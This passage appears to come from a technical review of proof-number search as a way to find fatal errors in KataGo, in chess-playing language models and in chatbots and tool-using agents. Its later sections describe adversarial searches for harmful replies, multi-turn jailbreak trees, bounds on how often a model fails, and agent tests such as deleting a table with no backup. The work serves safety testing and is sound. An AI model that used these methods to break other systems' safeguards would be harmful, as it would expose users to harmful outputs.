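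For example, suppose K is 3 and the attacker has one piece on level 2 and three on level 0. The high piece is worth 1/2 and the low ones 1/8 each, for a total of 7/8, so the defender can win. If the attacker separates the high piece from the low ones, the defender must destroy the high piece. The other three then move up to level 1, where they are worth 3/4 in total. If the defender destroyed the three low pieces instead, the high piece would reach the top at once. Raghu and colleagues call such a move a fatal mistake, because it turns a forced win into a forced loss.

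One network learned by reinforcement learning, from winning and losing games. A second network learned to pick the correct move in the positions the first had met. The second network chose the correct move more often but lost more games, and the difference grew with the number of levels. The first network made more mistakes overall but far fewer fatal ones. A tester who measures only how often a program finds the best move could therefore rank the weaker network higher.

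The networks also sometimes chose to destroy an empty set and leave a piece in play, although there is never a reason to do so. Defenders trained only against a perfect attacker did noticeably worse against a weaker one that divided the pieces unevenly. Similarly, KataGo lost to a novice-level adversary because practice against strong play had not prepared it for unusual moves.

Few games have a formula like this, but an endgame database, such as the one for checkers, contains the same information for positions with few pieces. A life-and-death solver, which works out whether a group of stones in Go can survive, could provide it for local fights. Either would let a tester count fatal mistakes in a game that people actually play.

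### Where proof-number search could help

Proof-number search could not realistically have found the cyclic attack from an empty board. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary began building the inner group at move 20 and started to surround KataGo's stones at move 74. KataGo made its deciding error at move 189. The adversary made 58 moves from move 74 up to that error. Even if the search considered only ten candidates for each of those moves and KataGo had one fixed reply to each, there would be 10⁵⁸ lines. With single replies, the proof numbers would also all be tied, so they would not help the search choose between lines.

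The adversaries learned the strategy in stages during training. Early ones beat weak versions of KataGo with simple captures that followed no consistent plan. Later ones attacked large groups that were short of liberties, and they settled on ring-shaped groups only about halfway through training. Proof-number search has no comparable way to build on partial successes from one opponent to the next.

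The end of the attack is much shorter. Wang and colleagues took 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits and found the last move at which KataGo could still have won. The capture came an average of 6.36 moves later. In 25 wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.36 moves, probably because the adversary had learned to set traps that were harder to foresee.

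After the deciding error, KataGo can't save the ring whatever it plays. A solver can therefore include every legal reply and look for a strict proof that the ring will be captured, a result that can be checked against the rules. If an eight-move trap gave KataGo ten relevant replies at each of four turns, the proof tree would have at most 10,000 endings. The real trees would probably be larger, because the averages include only the delaying moves that KataGo played, while a proof must cover every possible one.

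Such a solver could do some of the work of finding deciding errors. A Go expert had to do this by hand, which was slow and kept the samples small. The solver could confirm each error with one search before the move and one after it. KataGo itself is unreliable for this check. In five positions from games it had lost with one million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion. Proof-number search does not need the network's estimates, so the same misjudgment would not affect it, although it might run out of time or memory.

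A solver could also help the adversary finish its games. In 50 games against KataGo with one million visits, the adversary lost nine, and the expert found that it had missed a forced win in five of them. Winning those five would have raised its win rate from 82 to 92 per cent. The adversary found the right move in all five when it simulated KataGo's search more accurately, but one position needed 100,000 simulated visits at each of KataGo's nodes. With 600 visits of its own, the adversary would need up to 60 million simulated visits per move. A solver would not need to simulate KataGo, because its proof would cover every reply.

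The most useful application may be to look for new traps. For each position in a collection, the tester could get KataGo's move and then use a solver to check whether that move allows a forced capture. KataGo would choose only that one move, and the solver would consider every legal reply afterwards. A proof would reveal a fatal mistake that KataGo actually makes. Each position would require one KataGo move, plus the solver's time.

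The main difficulty is choosing the positions, because rings are very rare in normal games. A tester could take positions from records of the adversary's games, or create them by adding stones if less realistic positions are acceptable. Nobody seems to have tried this with proof-number search. Traps of six to eight moves may also be short enough for alpha-beta to find, so a fair test should use both methods on the same positions.

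## What can be searched in language models

Programs such as KataGo choose only from the legal moves. A language model trained on chess writes its moves as text, so it can also make illegal ones, which a short program can detect. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) played legal moves against 24 small language models to provoke illegal replies. This seems to be the closest published work to a proof-number search against a language model.

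### Chess learned from lists of moves

The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and each has 86 million parameters. They learned chess from lists of moves such as "e2e4". Three of the six training collections contained random legal games (half a million, 2 million and 10 million). The others contained half a million high-quality games, 8 million games by chess engines, and 16 million games by people on the website Lichess. Balogh and Jelasity trained four models on each collection. Two learned to predict the next move, and two learned to spread their probability over all legal moves. One model of each pair also learned to output the positions of the pieces.

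A model is *sound* if it never makes an illegal move in a game that has been legal so far. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a list of moves s, and let m(s) be the model's reply. Then the model is sound if m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal list s after which at least one legal move exists. This definition covers absurd games as well as sensible ones, and a single illegal reply in any of them proves that the model is not sound.

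The tester played White and the model played Black, with greedy decoding. Each model's games started from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from its own training games. Balogh and Jelasity compared five ways of choosing White's moves. The table shows how often each method made two of the models fail. Both had learned only to predict the next move, one from 10 million random games and the other from the 16 million human games.

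| White picks the legal move... | Random-game model | Human-game model |
|---|---|---|
| after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply | 97.2% | about 38.5% |
| after which a decoder attached to the model misreads the board most | 54.1% | about 6% |
| that the model considers least likely | 51.6% | about 7% |
| at random | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| that the model considers most likely | 17.2% | 28.7% |

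The method in the first row won at least 97.2 per cent of its games against each of the 12 models trained on random games. These totals also include games that the model wrongly marked as over, which account for 50.2 of the 97.2 percentage points in the first row. These false endings break the rules too, and a program can detect them just as easily.

The decoder in the second row reads the position of the pieces from the model's internal activations. Choosing moves to confuse it worked worse than random play against both models, and Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the models hardly use this information when choosing a move. Such signals may therefore be a poor guide for a search.

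### Legal almost every time

On ordinary games not seen in training, the models from the three largest collections made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time. The model with the highest score learned to spread its probability over all the legal moves in the human games. With an error rate of 0.02 per cent, it should fail in about 1.5 per cent of games with 75 replies, but it failed in 91.4 per cent of games against an opponent that played random legal moves.

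Long games probably cause most of these failures. No training game had more than 150 moves, counting both players, and many of the models became extremely unreliable past that length. Balogh and Jelasity give causes for only 16.7 of the 91.4 points, with 15.1 from illegal moves and 1.6 from false endings.

The much greater robustness that the table shows for the human-game model depends on familiar openings. The strongest method succeeded about 38.5 per cent of the time from those openings, but 66.7 per cent when the game began with 20 random legal moves, 78.5 per cent after 40 and 86.4 per cent after 60. Even an opponent who kept playing at random after those 60 moves succeeded 49.5 per cent of the time, more than the strongest method did from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that a model trained on sensible games keeps returning the game to familiar positions, where the full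 rules rarely matter.

They also let the models sample each token from the four most probable ones. Against the human-game model, the strongest method then won 65.4 per cent of games, but White won almost as often, 62.3 per cent, by playing the moves to which the model gave the highest probability. Many of these failures therefore seem to result from unlucky sampling during a long game, with little contribution from the opponent's skill.

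### Looking further than one reply

The strongest method looks one reply ahead and never takes a move back. It found no failure in about 615 of its 1,000 games against the human-game model, although a different line from the same opening might have led to one. Proof-number search could look for such lines, but nobody seems to have tried it.

White's positions would be OR nodes and the model's would be AND nodes. An illegal reply would be a win for the tester, and a legal reply would be an open leaf, because White has to keep playing. Checkmate would count as a loss for the tester, since the definition of soundness asks nothing of a model that has no legal move. If the tester counts four replies to each move, the numbers start like this:

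| Replies to White's move | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|
| four illegal | 0 | ∞ |
| three illegal, one legal | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| four legal | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1 |

This ranking can differ from that of the one-step method. Suppose that after move A the model has one illegal reply at 40 per cent probability and three legal ones at 20 per cent each. After move B it has three illegal replies at 20 per cent each and one legal reply at 40 per cent. The one-step method picks the move with the most probable single illegal reply, which is A. Proof-number search picks B, because its proof number is 1 and A's is 3. If the model samples its replies, B also has the higher chance of an immediate failure, at 60 per cent compared with 40 for A.

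Balogh and Jelasity tested a variant that adds up the probabilities of the illegal replies and would therefore also choose B. Against replies sampled from the human-game model, it won 56.1 per cent of games, fewer than the original method. They suspect that the variant did worse because it evaluates whole moves, while the model samples tokens. A search that counts whole replies could have the same problem.

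The sampling rule helps a search by limiting the model's replies. Most moves take two tokens, one for the starting square and one for the destination. With four options for each token, the model has at most 16 possible replies, apart from pawn promotions, which need a third token. Listing them takes five runs of the network, one for the starting squares and one for the destinations from each. If White has 30 legal moves, expanding a position takes about 150 runs. The AND nodes can then include every reply the model could sample, so a proof would hold whichever replies it sampled.

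Such proofs may be rare, because every one of the 16 replies must be illegal or lead to a later forced failure. The search would probably concentrate on positions where Black has few legal moves. If Black has only two, at most two of the 16 replies can be legal, so the proof number starts at 2 or less. Checks create such positions, as they do in shogi puzzles. The most common errors in the experiments also included trying to move a piece that could not legally move, for instance because the model had to respond to a check. A tester who cares only about likely failures could count fewer replies and accept a proof with a lower guaranteed win rate.

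With greedy decoding, the preference for B over A disappears, because the model's only reply to A is illegal and A wins at once. Every move that gets a legal reply has a proof number of 1, even if the model nearly chose an illegal one. The tester could restore some guidance by weighting each step as in the chemistry search, with 1 − log P, where P is the highest probability of an illegal reply. A step then has a weight of 1.9 if P is 40 per cent and 5.6 if it is 1 per cent, so the program first tries positions where an illegal reply is more likely.

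Balogh and Jelasity have published their models, code and data, so others could test this fairly easily. A fair trial would compare the one-step method, a search with these costs, and proof-number search on the same openings, with the same number of network runs for each.

### From chess to conversation

In open conversation, listing the inputs fails first because there are far too many possible messages. This is also the least serious failure, since it weakens only a disproof.

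The next problem is counting the replies, and it is more serious because a proof needs an answer to every reply. Checking whether the goal has been reached can still be possible. For example, a program can check whether a chatbot has revealed a password, just as it can check a chess move. If the goal is a harmful answer, the tester needs a judge, and the results are subject to the judge's errors, but even a perfect judge would not make the replies easier to count.

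*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) searches a tree of conversations using average success instead of counting, and a judge model decides what qualifies as success.

### How many replies a search can count

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives the best measure of how hard the counting is. Its program builds a tree of possible replies to one prompt, token by token. It always extends the unfinished reply with the highest probability, and a checking program labels complete replies as safe or unsafe. If the safe replies found so far have a total probability of 60 per cent and the unsafe ones 15 per cent, the chance of a safe reply must be between 60 and 85 per cent. These bounds are certain, given the checking program's labels, and they tighten as the tree grows. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program of this kind can settle all the branches above a chosen probability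 in fewer runs of the model.

In one test, five models replied to 300 prompts designed to bring out toxic text, with replies of at most 32 tokens. The search program usually stopped because no remaining branch had a probability above 0.1 per cent. Together, those branches still held an average of 21.5 to 39 per cent of the total probability, depending on the model. If every turn of a conversation were like this, a strategy that beat all the settled replies would be guaranteed to win only 23 to 48 per cent of three-turn conversations. One turn could also have hundreds of replies above the 0.1 per cent limit, and the proof tree would need an answer to each. Most chat answers are much longer than 32 tokens, which makes counting the replies even harder.

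For a single prompt, these bounds are more useful than a proof tree, because the tester makes no choices after the prompt and only needs to know how often the model fails. For one model with 12 billion parameters, the program established that 281 of the 300 prompts had more than a 10 per cent chance of a toxic reply. A sampling method with the same limit on model runs established this for only 52. The program took about two minutes per prompt, but it needs the model's token probabilities.

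Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, concentrate on the branches that lead to harmful replies. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful replies found so far gives a valid lower bound on the chance of harm, since unexplored branches can only raise the total. This bound can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. They use the model's internal activations to choose which branches to explore, and a poor choice wastes time but cannot make the bound false.

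### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

When harmful replies are extremely rare, a tester can estimate their probability without listing them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions (2026)* uses importance sampling. It draws replies from a modified version of the model that produces harm more often, and weights each one to correct for the change. A harmful reply that is 100 times as likely in the modified model counts as one hundredth of a failure. This takes far fewer samples than sampling from the original model, but it gives only an estimate, whereas Nazeri and colleagues' lower bound is certain.

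*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of test queries to forecast failures among the much larger number that a model receives in use. For each test query, it measures the probability p, however small, of the unwanted behaviour. For the most dangerous query in a set, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the set grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. With natural logarithms, −log p has halved from 13.8 to 6.9. Halving it again gives a forecast of about 3 per cent for the worst query in 10,000, and halving it once more gives about 18 per cent for the worst in 100,000.

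Forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of the misuse cases. The method uses only the ten highest values in the test set, so chance can strongly affect the forecasts. It also assumes that the later queries come from the same source as the test queries. A proof tree describes a tester who adapts each input to the last reply, which breaks this assumption.

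### Bounds for whole conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* that every language model fails somewhere in a large enough space of conversations, so finding one failure is little help in judging which model is safer. Instead of searching for failures, they define a probability distribution over sequences of questions, sample 50 sequences and calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate.

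In one set of cybercrime tests, the median interval for the failure rate was 72.1 to 93.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0 to 7.1 per cent for Amazon's Nova Premier, which had no failures in 50 conversations. Both models date from 2025. A judge model decided what counted as a failure, and the intervals do not account for its errors.

The objection is fair where the proof is a single line against greedy replies. It is weaker when the proof beats many replies at each turn, because a model can fail in some conversations without any single strategy being able to defeat it. The interval estimates how often the model fails when conversations are drawn from the chosen distribution, whereas the proof tree shows what a particular strategy can achieve. With 100 questions to choose from at each of five turns, there are 10 billion possible sequences. If all are equally likely, a failure rate of 7.1 per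 cent still allows 710 million failing sequences, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a disproof, because its bounds cover every attacker in a given class, including adaptive ones. If a model stays safe on any turn with probability at least p, whatever the attacker does and whatever safe state the conversation has reached, then it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. For p = 0.95, this lower bound is 60 per cent over ten turns and 36 per cent over twenty. The coverage bound on a tester's win rate shrinks with each turn in the same way.

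Grouping similar conversations improves the bound. Without groups, for example, 20 turns at p = 0.9 give a bound of only 12 per cent. If 17 of those turns stay within a group, where the model is 98 per cent safe, and three move between groups, where it is 70 per cent safe, the bound rises to 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24 per cent. That is still low, and the formal guarantee covers only small edits to reference messages, such as five changed characters in the main experiments, not completely new messages written by an attacker.

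### Agents in test environments

An agent that acts through software tools may suit proof-number search better than a chatbot does, because a test environment can save and restore its state and a program can check for a forbidden result. Suppose an agent that manages a database has six permitted actions and fails if it deletes a table with no backup. If the tester picks one of ten requests at each turn, a three-turn search has (10 × 6)³ = 216,000 endings, of which a proof tree contains at most 6³ = 216.

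Counting all six actions would probably rule out a proof, because one of them is likely to be harmless, such as asking a person for help. The tester should therefore count only the likely actions, and the coverage bound then gives a minimum win rate.

This calculation can be wrong if the agent keeps notes. Many agents write text before each action and reread it later. Two runs with the same action but different notes are then different positions, and a second input that works after one may fail after the other. If the system keeps only a log of actions, there are just six replies. An agent that writes its own shell commands is harder to search because its actions are free text.

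Testers sometimes start an agent partway through a long task, which would also make a search much shorter. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies what such tests can establish about the danger that an agent completes a harmful task with several steps. In its setting, testers prepare a starting state for each step, run the agent from there a few times, and record no successes.

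The conclusion depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and the agent has 100 attempts in total, where an attempt means trying one step once. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the bound on its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, the bound is 3.9 per cent. In another example, the testers record ten failures at each of four steps and want 97.5 per cent confidence that the overall risk is at most 1 per cent. That record is enough for 169 attempts if the agent starts over after each failure, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

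The calculation also assumes that, whatever has happened earlier in a run, the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than from the prepared states. If this is true only on average, the estimate can be too low. Suppose the agent has a hidden advantage in 1 per cent of runs and succeeds at every step in them, but always fails in the rest. Tests of single steps show a 1 per cent success rate, which suggests a one-in-10,000 chance of completing two steps in a row. The true chance is one in 100, because the same runs succeed at both steps.

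A search that starts from prepared states has the same weakness. A proof shows that the tester can force a failure from a prepared state, but not that the tester can get the agent there. An agent that reaches the state by itself also has a different history and may act differently. The tester should therefore replay the complete strategy from the real starting point.

### Existing searches with language models

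Papers since June 2024 that combine proof-number search with language models seem to deal only with games and theorem proving. None appears to treat the language model as the opponent.

In theorem proving, the language model helps with the search. *Aristotle (2025)* describes a prover in which a language model proposes the steps of an and–or search. The program picks the most promising step, then works on the hardest goal that remains after it, much as proof-number search looks for the reply that is easiest to turn into a loss. It can also try to prove the negation of a goal, which lets it abandon false goals early. It makes these choices using confidence bounds, as Monte Carlo tree search does, rather than proof numbers.
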